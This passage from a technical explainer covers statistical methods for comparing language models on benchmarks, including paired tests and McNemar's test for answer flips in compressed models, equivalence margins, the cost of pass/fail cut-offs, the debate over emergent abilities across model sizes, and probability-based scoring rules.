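For the compressed model, the standard error is √((0.11 − 0.0001) ÷ 1,000), or about 1.05 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the true change probably lies between a loss of 3.1 points and a gain of 1.1.

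A reader with only the two accuracies would have to treat them as independent:

unpaired standard error = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ N)

With both accuracies near 70%, this gives about 2.05 points, almost twice as much. The unpaired formula allows for the chance that one model got easier questions, which can't happen when both answer the same ones. Without pairing, the developer would need nearly four times as many questions to reach the same precision.

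Averaging several runs per item reduces the error further. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models at about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to be significant at the 5% level in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired one with averaging. Averaging helps so much because prediction noise usually exceeded data noise in paired comparisons across the many model pairs in Wang's data.

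### McNemar's test

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that only the items on which two sets of results disagree can show which is better. The 640 items that both versions got right and the 250 that both got wrong favour neither. If the versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's statistic is:

(right to wrong − wrong to right)² ÷ (right to wrong + wrong to right)

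Here the test statistic is 10² ÷ 110, or about 0.91, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. An exact calculation gives a p-value of about 0.39, so 110 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 50 about 39% of the time. The 110 flips would have to split 66 to 44, a loss of 2.2 points, for the p-value to fall below 5%.

With fewer flips, a loss of 1 point can be strong evidence of a real gap. If 11 items had gone from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right, the p-value would be about 0.006.

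### Flips in compressed models

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced flip counting for compressed models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. On seven benchmarks, they tested six ways of storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Accuracy typically changed by 2 points or less, but often at least 5% of the items flipped, and in the worst case 13.6% did. Removing a model's last few layers also left accuracy nearly unchanged while flips rose steadily.

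Compressing a model can correct almost as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the probabilities of the two most probable options. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit version changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones, and some of the changed wrong answers became correct.

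They argue that a compressed model should imitate the original, so developers should report how far its answers have moved as well as its accuracy. But flips also occur when nobody has compressed anything. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total, then repeated the identical command. The rerun flipped 331 items, all but three of them in a set of hard mathematics problems, where 6.6% of the items flipped. They then compared several compressed versions with the original:

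| Change to Llama-3.1 8B | Items flipped | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical rerun) | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and stored context | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | below 0.000001 |

The two 8-bit versions flipped nearly the same number of items, but only one lost accuracy. A 5% limit on flips would reject both, and a 2-point limit on accuracy loss would accept both. Kübler and colleagues therefore use a one-sided McNemar's test, which detects only losses by comparing how many items flipped from correct to incorrect with how many flipped the other way.

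The smallest loss they highlight was 0.29 points, for a 70-billion-parameter model on 20,282 items, where 453 answers flipped from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right. They say such a drop can be "confidently attributed" to real degradation. That is a little strong, because the p-value was 0.025 and the study covered 13 compressed versions, flagging a version if any of three tests gave a p-value below 5%. This rule could raise false alarms up to 15% of the time, although simulations suggest the actual rate is lower. It also flags a version of Llama-3.1 8B with only its weights in 8 bits, which lost just 0.11 points.

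When a model answers each item ten times, treating those answers as ten separate items makes the p-value misleadingly small, because the benchmark still contains only one such item. Kübler and colleagues average the runs for each item and then use a permutation test. The test randomly decides whether to swap the two models' scores on each item, repeats this many times, and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one.

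### Showing that two models are equivalent

A p-value of 0.39 doesn't show that the compressed model in the example is as good as the original, because the test may have had too few items to detect a difference. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, proposes that developers choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and claim equivalence only if a 90% interval for the paired difference lies entirely within that margin.

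The example fails the equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. Its 90% interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 0.7, so the data show neither a loss nor equivalence. Most published evaluations of compressed models are also inconclusive. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons, each between an original and a compressed model on one task. About 70% of those from older community releases showed neither a loss nor equivalence, as did 78% of those from one vendor's newer releases.

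The number of items needed depends on the flip rate f and the margin m:

items needed = 6.18 × f ÷ m²

For f = 0.11 and m = 0.02, the formula gives about 1,700 items, and halving the margin quadruples that number. Difficulty alone does not determine the number of items needed. The formula gives 749 for GPQA and 2,164 for the easier MMLU, because compression typically flipped 4.8% of GPQA items and 14% of MMLU items.

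These sample sizes give only about a 60% chance of certifying two truly equal models as equivalent, not the 80% that Singh states. The interval has to lie within both ends of the margin, but the formula accounts for a miss at only one end. An 80% chance requires a constant of 8.56, which raises every sample size by 39%, to about 2,350 items in the example.

Across the 1,707 comparisons, the median share of flips was 12% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, a ratio of about five. This ratio depends on the number of items as well as on the models. If 12% of items flip and each direction is equally likely, the typical net change is 2.3 points on 100 items, a ratio of about 5, and 0.7 points on 1,000 items, a ratio of about 16. A high ratio is not in itself evidence of damage. The 145 comparisons with exactly equal accuracy are more informative, because some items still flipped in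 128 of them.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a margin in advance, and none came with item-level results for the relevant tasks. Five gave too little information to assess. Of the other 11, ten used enough items to meet Singh's requirement for a 2-point margin, so the main problem was how the claims were reported.

A last experiment compared two 4-bit compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which are both calibrated on a sample of text. Singh ran both methods on the same five samples. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on the sample. For Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 GSM8K problems, the methods' averages were 0.58 points apart, while 17.7% of items flipped between them. A developer choosing between two such methods should therefore repeat the compression with different samples, because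 rerunning a single compressed model would not reveal this variation.

### Do flips on near ties matter to a user?

If a model gave two options probabilities of 0.34 and 0.33, it was close to guessing, so we can infer little about its knowledge from a swap between them. Someone who asks a new question cares about the chance of a correct answer, which falls by about one percentage point in the worked example, whether 10 items flipped or 110.

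For someone who already relies on particular answers, the 60 new failures matter more than the net loss of 10. Suppose the 1,000 items are invoice layouts from a firm's suppliers, and staff have checked which ones the old version reads correctly. After the change, 60 layouts that used to work fail. Another 50 now work, but the firm gains little from them if staff still type those invoices in by hand.

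Dutta and colleagues also argue that flips signal damage that multiple-choice accuracy misses. When they had GPT-4 grade replies to the 80 two-part conversations of MT-Bench, compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. That supports using flips as a warning sign. But stronger compression causes more flips and also degrades the writing, so the correlation doesn't prove that the near-tie flips themselves caused harm. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely matches the intended use.

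A developer who wants to replace a model without disturbing its users should therefore compare the flips between the old and new models with the flips between two identical runs of the old one. If the old invoice reader also changed its result on 11% of layouts between runs, the staff's list was never reliable, and compression may not have affected it.

### What turning a grade into right or wrong costs

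The tests so far start from scores of 0 and 1. When those scores come from applying a pass/fail cut-off to a grade, a comparison needs more items to detect the same improvement than it would using the grades themselves.

Suppose grades follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the cut-off is at the median, so that half the outputs pass. A small rise of d in the mean grade raises the pass rate by about 0.4 × d ÷ σ. On N items, the standard error is σ ÷ √N for the mean grade and 0.5 ÷ √N for the pass rate. Dividing each rise by its standard error gives:

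mean grade: d√N ÷ σ

pass rate: 0.8 × d√N ÷ σ

The information in a measure goes with the square of this ratio, and 0.8² is about 0.64 (exactly 2 ÷ π). The pass rate therefore keeps about 64% of the information about the mean, and a maintainer needs 1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.57 times as many items, or 57% more. The loss grows as the cut-off moves away from the median:

| Share of outputs that pass | Information kept | Items needed, compared with using grades |
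|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 20% or 80% | 49% | 2.0 times |
| 10% or 90% | 34% | 2.9 times |
| 5% or 95% | 22% | 4.5 times |

These figures assume normal grades, the same standard deviation for both models, a small difference between the models, many items and an unpaired comparison. The loss is larger in a paired comparison, because a cut-off also removes much of the agreement between the two models. If their grades on the same items are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, a paired comparison of pass rates at the median keeps only about 31% of the information, so it needs more than three times as many items as a paired comparison of the grades themselves.

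Medical statisticians have warned for decades against splitting continuous variables into categories. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* cites Cohen's finding that splitting a normal variable at its mean weakens its correlation with other variables, and that splitting it further from the mean weakens the correlation more. The size of the loss depends on the statistical model. For one effect size, a table in *Let Continuous Outcome Variables Remain Continuous* shows that a binary outcome requires 1.6 times as many observations as a continuous one when half the outcomes are successes, and 7.7 times as many when a tenth are.

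Converting grades to pass or fail can also weaken the evidence for a gap on language benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues graded answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by their word overlap with reference answers. In a test for a drop in performance in a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B, the p-value was 0.00001 with the original grades and 0.042 with pass/fail scores split at 0.5. For an 8-bit version, it rose from 0.0014 to 0.047.

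Grades don't help if only a pass has any value, because a model can raise its mean grade by improving outputs that still fail. *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* lists legitimate uses for cut-offs, such as making treatment decisions and presenting results that are easier to interpret, like the share of babies born underweight. The distributional approach calculates that share from the mean and standard deviation of the birthweights, which avoids the loss of precision from dichotomising. A benchmark could estimate its pass rate from its grades in the same way, if the assumed distribution fits the grades well near the cut-off.

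### Reporting a small lead

The result for the compressed model can be reported in two sentences: "The new version scored 1.0 point lower on the same 1,000 items (95% interval: 3.1 lower to 1.1 higher). Sixty items went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right." The report should also give the number of runs per item, the number format and the flip rate of an identical rerun. Publishing every item's score lets readers test other pairs of models.

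Readers often have only a table of accuracies. They can still estimate the paired standard error of a gap with Wang's rule of thumb, which is based on a large number of model pairs. The error is roughly √(p(1 − p) ÷ N), where p is the accuracy of either model and N is the number of items. For models scoring around 80% on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified, that is 1.8 points, so a lead needs to be about 3.5 points to be significant. The rule assumes one run per item. It overstates the error for closely related models, such as a model and its compressed version, because they disagree on fewer items.

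An interval around each model's score is a poor substitute for an interval around the difference between the two scores. In the worked example, each model's 95% interval would extend about 2.8 points either way, and such intervals can overlap even when the paired difference is clearly significant. Wang also points out that no single error bar for a model can suit every comparison, since the model may agree with one competitor on nearly every item and with another on far fewer.

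When leads are small, leaderboards can give each model a range of ranks. Suppose model A is significantly better than C, but B can't be separated from either. Then A ranks 1–2, B ranks 1–3 and C ranks 2–3. Ties don't work here because A would tie with B and B with C, although A and C are not tied. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear significantly different at the 5% level. A leaderboard that tests every pair therefore needs a stricter threshold than a developer who compares two models chosen in advance.

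## Reading a sudden jump across model sizes

Developers also use benchmarks to compare models in a family that differ mainly in size. Sometimes every small model scores close to zero and the largest one scores 60% or 80%. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. The large model may have learned something that the small ones lack, or it may just be more reliable at each part of a task that earns credit only if every part is right.

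### The 2022 claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of score against scale, performance stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above chance. The paper argues that nobody could have predicted such a rise by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Several examples of sudden jumps come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. On its arithmetic task, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On the multiple-choice exams of MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Low scores before a jump can mislead developers.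 When the largest GPT-3 model failed a test of word meanings called Word in Context, its developers suspected the model's design or training objective. But Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic accuracy looks sharper than it was partly because the word "random" is used loosely. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* describes GPT-3's multi-digit addition as approximately random from 100 million to 13 billion parameters. For three-digit sums, however, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. A random guess would be right about 0.1% of the time, so the 13-billion-parameter model was already far above chance.

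The second is the lack of any GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 7 points when model size roughly doubled, then by 72 points when it grew 13-fold. If an answer consists of three independent digits, the three accuracies correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. That is a gain in per-digit accuracy of 64 points per tenfold increase in size before the supposed jump, and 44 points during it.

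The debate that followed involves three separate claims: that the models' outputs changed gradually with size, that the metric caused the jump, and that someone could have predicted the jump. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. An abrupt change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature, and outputs can improve gradually at a rate that nobody knows in advance.

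### A steady loss and a steep score

Schaeffer and colleagues published the best-known challenge to the 2022 claim a year later. They start from a regularity that developers had observed many times. As models grow, their average loss per token, which is the negative log-likelihood of the correct token, falls along a smooth curve. Suppose it follows a power law in the number of parameters N, with constants c > 0 and α < 0:

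loss per token = (N ÷ c)^α

The probability of getting a token right is then:

p = e^(−loss)

Putting p into the formula for answers with L parts gives the expected exact match, and the expected number of wrong tokens follows from p directly:

expected exact match = p^L = e^(−L × loss)

expected wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to a five-token answer. The sizes are those of the four GPT models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, while the constants (c = 1 billion, α = −0.5) are only illustrative:

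| Parameters | Loss per token | Probability per token | Exact match | Wrong tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 billion | 1.69 | 18% | 0.02% | 4.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.88 | 42% | 1.2% | 2.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.39 | 68% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 175 billion | 0.08 | 93% | 69% | 0.4 |

Exact match seems to jump only at the larger model sizes, whereas the number of wrong tokens falls substantially with each increase in size. A small test exaggerates this contrast. The smallest model would probably get none of 200 items right, and the test would need about 14,000 items for a 95% chance of even one success. Skipping intermediate sizes also exaggerates the contrast, since a model with 34 billion parameters would score 42%, about halfway up the jump.

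The formula also fits a pattern in the list of abilities that Wei and colleagues compiled. In the GPT-3 family, three-digit addition and subtraction appear at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions appear at 175 billion. Longer answers need a higher p to reach the same score, so arithmetic with more digits should appear at larger model sizes.

The formula can't show whether GPT-3's outputs really improved gradually, which is a question for experiments.

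### Rescoring GPT-3's sums

Schaeffer and colleagues had the four GPT models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. They scored the same outputs in two ways. Exact match showed the familiar jump for answers of four or five digits. Token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to reach the reference answer, improved steadily with model size.

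They also generated more test items, and on these larger sets every model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

For these two tasks, the results support the claims that the outputs changed gradually and that exact match produced the jump. They are much weaker evidence that the jump was predictable, because the researchers did not forecast a model's score before measuring it. They also tested only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so an abrupt change between those two sizes would look the same as a gradual one.

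Berti and colleagues object that edit distance ignores the size of an error, so 2724 is only one edit away from a correct answer of 9724. But edit distance serves here to detect change in the outputs, not to measure how useful they are. Berti and colleagues also point out that the chart for the larger test sets has a logarithmic axis, and that accuracy still climbs from under 10% to nearly 100% between the last two models. The larger test sets show that the small models' accuracy was above zero, but they don't make the later rise any smaller. Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues describe the match between formula and data as qualitative, with no error bounds or statistical test.

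### Which metrics produce jumps?

Other model families with reported jumps were closed to outside researchers at the time, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-Bench scores. They used an existing measure of how abruptly a score changes across model sizes:

emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

The result is negative if the lowest score comes at a larger model size than the highest. At most five of the 39 BIG-Bench metrics showed possible emergence for any combination of task and model family.

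This measure is unreliable when there are few model sizes. According to Berti and colleagues, a combination had to score above 100 to count as emergent. In their example, four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% score only 8.5, although the results look like a jump. GPT-3's three accuracies on three-digit sums score 1.5. Yet three accuracies of exactly zero followed by one of 5% would give an infinite score.

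A list of abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand avoids this problem. More than 92% of the emergent cases on it involved either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That links the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but the strength of the link depends on how common the two metrics were. If 90% of all tasks used them, 92% would be no surprise. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores a task with several metrics, and that the others rarely showed a jump. They add that anyone who searches through about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families will find some jumps by luck. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but those figures multiply to 88,000.)

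Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the metric explained the jump. For three tasks that require written answers, they plotted every metric that BIG-Bench provides, including some with partial credit, and found the jump under all of them. But a metric with partial credit can still change a lot when the output changes slightly. BLEU, a translation metric that counts shared word sequences, gives 0 to a perfect three-word answer because the answer contains no four-word sequence to match. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a small rise in the error rate per token made BLEU fall sharply.

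In the 2022 paper, LaMDA's loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved with size even among models that scored at chance, so the probabilities were changing before the scores did. On the three of these tasks that required written answers, the loss curve also bent at the size where the score jumped. The metric may therefore have magnified a real change in the models, at least on those tasks.

### LaMDA and the vision models

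Schaeffer and colleagues next took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the true value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so a lower score is better.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, dispute what that improvement means. On four-option questions with evenly distributed correct answers, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although neither model's answers depend on the question. A falling Brier score may therefore mean only that a model has become less overconfident. Du and colleagues calculate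 that only the largest model did better than uniform guessing on the four LaMDA tasks. They had to infer how the published scores were scaled, but if they are right, this rescoring is poor evidence that the ability grew gradually.

The last experiments deliberately produced jumps in vision models. In small networks that compress and reconstruct images, error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Other networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the metric gave credit only if every image in a set was classified correctly. These experiments confirm that a metric can create a jump, but they cannot show how many of the reported jumps in language models arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not rule out real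 ones.

### A turning point under three measures

Du and colleagues provide the most direct counter-evidence. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion training tokens. They plotted each benchmark score against pre-training loss (the average loss on the training text) instead of against model size. The points from all three models fell on the same curve.

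Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese version of GSM8K and a set of Chinese exams called C-Eval stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. Both measures had a turning point at the same loss as accuracy, so accuracy's all-or-nothing scoring did not create the turning point on these two exams. The Brier score had fallen somewhat before then, but it was still no better than the 0.75 of uniform guessing.

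Scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, however, so the curve bends rather than leaps. Du and colleagues tried the smooth measures only on the multiple-choice exams, so their result doesn't settle whether exact match sharpened the curve for GSM8K. They don't explain why four such different benchmarks share a threshold, though they suggest that the four are harder. The multiple-choice format is an unlikely cause, since a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

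The threshold would have been hard to predict from small training runs. Du and colleagues trained 28 more models, with up to 6 billion parameters and on up to 500 billion tokens, and all stayed close to chance on the four benchmarks. Once the threshold is known, a developer can estimate when a larger model will reach it, but the value of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer. Equal loss also doesn't guarantee equal ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had matching losses but very different abilities after a change in the type of data.

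Their survey also covers an experiment in which Gu and colleagues found abrupt jumps in memorisation as model size increased. They mixed synthetic biographies into ordinary web text. If the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The sharp transitions with both model size and biography share were visible in the validation loss, which is a continuous measure. The experiment isolates one kind of memorisation, so it remains unclear how many benchmark jumps have the same cause.

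### Predicting a score from rare successes

If small models succeed very rarely, a precise enough measurement might reveal where the curve is heading. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, take this approach. They object to switching metrics because a smooth substitute doesn't explain why the score that people care about, such as exact match, rises suddenly. Their method, PassUntil, keeps the original pass/fail test and samples answers to an item until r of them pass. If that takes K samples:

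estimated success rate = r ÷ K

With up to 100,000 samples per item, they could measure success rates of about 0.001%. They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. If the power-law argument holds, the success rate for a model with N parameters should be:

success rate = e^(−k × N^(−a))

Here k and a are positive constants estimated from the smaller models. The formula predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter model's programming score on HumanEval to within 0.05% before training began.

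The illustrative table above shows how such a forecast works. The negative logarithms of the first three exact-match scores are 8.5, 4.4 and 1.9, which fall in proportion to 1 ÷ √N. Extending this pattern to 175 billion parameters gives 0.38, or an exact match of 69%. This forecast would not be possible if the test were too small to register any successes.

This is the best evidence that a steep rise can be predicted, but the forecast didn't extend far beyond the smaller models. One of them had 1.5 billion parameters, and the target was only 1.6 times as large. On some tasks, success rates rose smoothly but accelerated in a way the formula couldn't fit. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence and tentatively suggest that models develop several internal circuits for the same task. The method also doesn't work on multiple-choice items, because lucky guesses hide the small gains it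 is meant to detect, so it can't test the thresholds that Du and colleagues found on MMLU and C-Eval.

A maintainer who copies the method should correct its estimates, because r ÷ K is too high on average when r is small. Hu and colleagues set r as low as 1 or 2. If the true success rate is 1%, the estimate averages 4.7% with r = 1 and 1.9% with r = 2. When r is at least 2, (r − 1) ÷ (K − 1) is correct on average, provided sampling continues until the r-th success.

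### When the outcome depends on the seed

Most charts of score against model size show one trained model per size, because training is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random seed. At some sizes, the copies split into one group that failed and another that succeeded. As the models grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually.

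Suppose many copies of a model are trained at each size. Failed copies score 5%, successful ones score 80%, and the share of successes rises steadily from 10% to 90% over a range of sizes. The average score then rises steadily from 12.5% to 72.5%. A developer who trains only one model at each size sees the score jump between 5% and 80%, at sizes that depend on chance.

Berti and colleagues describe experiments with 200 to 250 small models per size on counting and addition tasks. For a test closer to ordinary language, the researchers partly reset two Qwen2.5 models and retrained them with 80 seeds on web text mixed with MMLU-style questions. The split into two groups also appeared in a continuous loss, so pass/fail scoring did not create it.

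Zhao and colleagues' findings suggest that both sides could be partly right. Individual runs can differ abruptly while the odds of success change gradually, and a developer might be able to predict the odds but not the result of the next run. But Zhao and colleagues don't explain what puts a particular run in one group or the other, and retraining a partly reset model may not resemble training a large one from scratch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by van der Wal and colleagues in which most abilities appeared at similar stages of training whatever the seed, although a few runs differed substantially.

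Averaging over many models can also hide abrupt changes. Sun and Wang analysed two sets of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks. However, the leaderboard mixes model families that may improve at different sizes, and Sun and Wang used a statistical method that produces smooth curves by design. Although their result is good evidence about the average model of a given size, it is therefore weak evidence about any one family.

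### Abrupt changes within a training run

Comparing checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a single training run removes differences in design and seed. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, because researchers have seen continuous measures change sharply during single runs.

Olsson and colleagues, for example, measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 50th token of a text from its loss on the 500th. The difference changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same period, the models formed induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. The overall loss curve had only a small bump.

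In 2026, Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped individual examples by how the loss on each one changed during training. Some groups improved abruptly even though no abrupt change was visible in the overall loss. The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues starts from a smooth average loss, but the loss on a particular kind of item may not be smooth even when the average is.

Behaviour can also change abruptly while the model's internal workings change gradually. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. Nanda and colleagues studied this in networks trained on modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The circuit for the general solution grew gradually before test performance improved. But they identified the circuit in the finished network and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints, so they did not predict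 the improvement in advance. Barez and colleagues note that most evidence for such early warnings is retrospective, and that quantitative findings about grokking may not carry over to large language models.

A new measure can have the same problem as exact match. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. They found an abrupt shift in its vocabulary, including the number of correct words, that did not appear in its loss curve, and they present this as evidence of a real transition. But a word is correct only if every letter is right, so the number of correct words can rise steeply for the same reason an exact-match score can. The study is also weak evidence about other models because it covers only this small one.

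The 2022 claim was about model size, but these transitions happen over training time. If a small model and a large one both go through a transition early in training, performance won't jump between the finished models. A jump across sizes appears only if some models finish training before they reach the transition.

### Testing a reported jump

Suppose models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters solve 0, 2 and 130 of 200 items, each with a five-digit answer. The easiest check is to rescore the saved outputs with a second scorer, which may accept correct answers from the small models that the first scorer rejected because of their format. If it doesn't, the next step is to measure the share of correct digits. Shares of 20%, 40% and 92% would mean that the outputs were already improving between the two smaller models. If both smaller models get 10% of the digits right, as random digits would,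 there is no sign of progress before the largest model. Any smooth measure needs a baseline like this. For the Brier score, it could be the score for giving every option the same probability.

Testing more items or drawing more samples can show whether a model that scores zero has a small but nonzero success rate. A model that fails all 200 items could still have a success rate of up to 1.5% (at 95% confidence). New items give a better estimate for the task as a whole, while repeated samples on the same items identify those the model can occasionally solve.

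The tenfold gap between the last two models is too wide to show where a jump occurs. A model with 20 billion parameters would narrow the gap. If training one is too expensive, checkpoints from the 70-billion-parameter model provide extra data points and only need to be tested. Du and colleagues found that checkpoints show the same trend as fully trained models but with more variation. For small models, training with several random seeds at each size shows whether the outcomes split into two groups.

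Testing each item several times shows whether the largest model always solves the same 130 items. If it does, those items may have something in common, such as being sums without carrying. Because items differ in difficulty, Hu and colleagues recommend fitting a separate curve to each item.

The last step is to predict the next model's score, with a range, before testing it. This is the only check that directly tests whether the jump was predictable. Sampling error alone can make the range wide. In the illustrative table, the 1.3-billion-parameter model solves 1.2% of the items, so on a 200-item test it could easily solve one or five. Combined with the 6.7-billion-parameter model's score of 14%, one success gives a forecast of 77% for the largest model, and five successes give 59%.

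Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a particular task, may help extend such forecasts to larger models. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues in which fine-tuning made an ability appear in less capable models. Snell and colleagues could use how this effect varied with the amount of fine-tuning data to predict whether the ability would appear without fine-tuning in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. A forecast for a model ten times as large, as in the example, goes well beyond that, so it needs a correspondingly wide range of predicted outcomes.

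## Scoring with probabilities instead of right and wrong

Two models that miss the same item may have given the correct answer very different probabilities, say 40% and 0.001%. Accuracy scores both 0, but a measure based on probabilities separates them. Developers use such measures mostly on small models, which solve too few hard items for accuracy to rank them. For example, a developer may train several small models on different collections of text and use their scores to choose the text for a large model. This works only if the text that scores best with small models also gives the developer the best large model, and some smooth measures meet this condition much better than others.

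### Three measures on one item

A benchmark might ask "What is the capital of Australia?" with the options Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. The scorer appends each option to the question and records the probability that the model gives to the option's text. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.20, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01. They add up to only 0.50 because the model could also have continued in other ways, such as "a planned city".

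The simplest measure is the raw probability of the correct option, here 0.20. The scorer can also ignore every continuation that isn't a listed option and rescale the rest:

restricted probability = raw probability of the correct option ÷ sum of the raw probabilities of all options = 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40

The restricted probabilities of the three wrong options are 0.50, 0.08 and 0.02. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. For these four restricted probabilities it is:

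Brier score = (1 − 0.40)² + (0 − 0.50)² + (0 − 0.08)² + (0 − 0.02)² = 0.62

It runs from 0, for complete confidence in the correct option, to 2, for complete confidence in a wrong one.

Bits per byte goes back to the raw probability and ignores the wrong options:

bits per byte = −log₂(raw probability of the reference answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes = 2.32 ÷ 8 = 0.29

Each halving of the probability adds one bit. An unaccented letter takes one byte, so "Canberra" takes eight. Bytes are a better unit than tokens for comparing models, because one model may treat "Canberra" as a single token while another splits it in two.

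These measures can disagree about whether a model is improving. Suppose a developer tests three checkpoints from one training run:

| | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Third checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of Canberra | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Raw probability of Sydney | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Raw probability of Melbourne and Perth together | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
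| Restricted probability of Canberra | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bits per byte improves throughout. The other measures improve at the second checkpoint and get worse at the third, where the model has learned to answer with the name of a city but is more strongly biased towards the wrong one. For someone who wants to know the capital, the third checkpoint is no better than the first, even though its bits per byte is better.

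### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule scores a forecast, which is a set of stated probabilities, once the outcome is known. Suppose a model meets 100 two-option questions that it can't distinguish, and option A is correct in 70 of them. The honest forecast for each is a 70% probability of A. A scoring rule is proper if no other forecast gets a better average score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast gets a worse one.

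| Stated probability of A | Average raw probability of the correct option (higher is better) | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average bits (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.60 | infinite |

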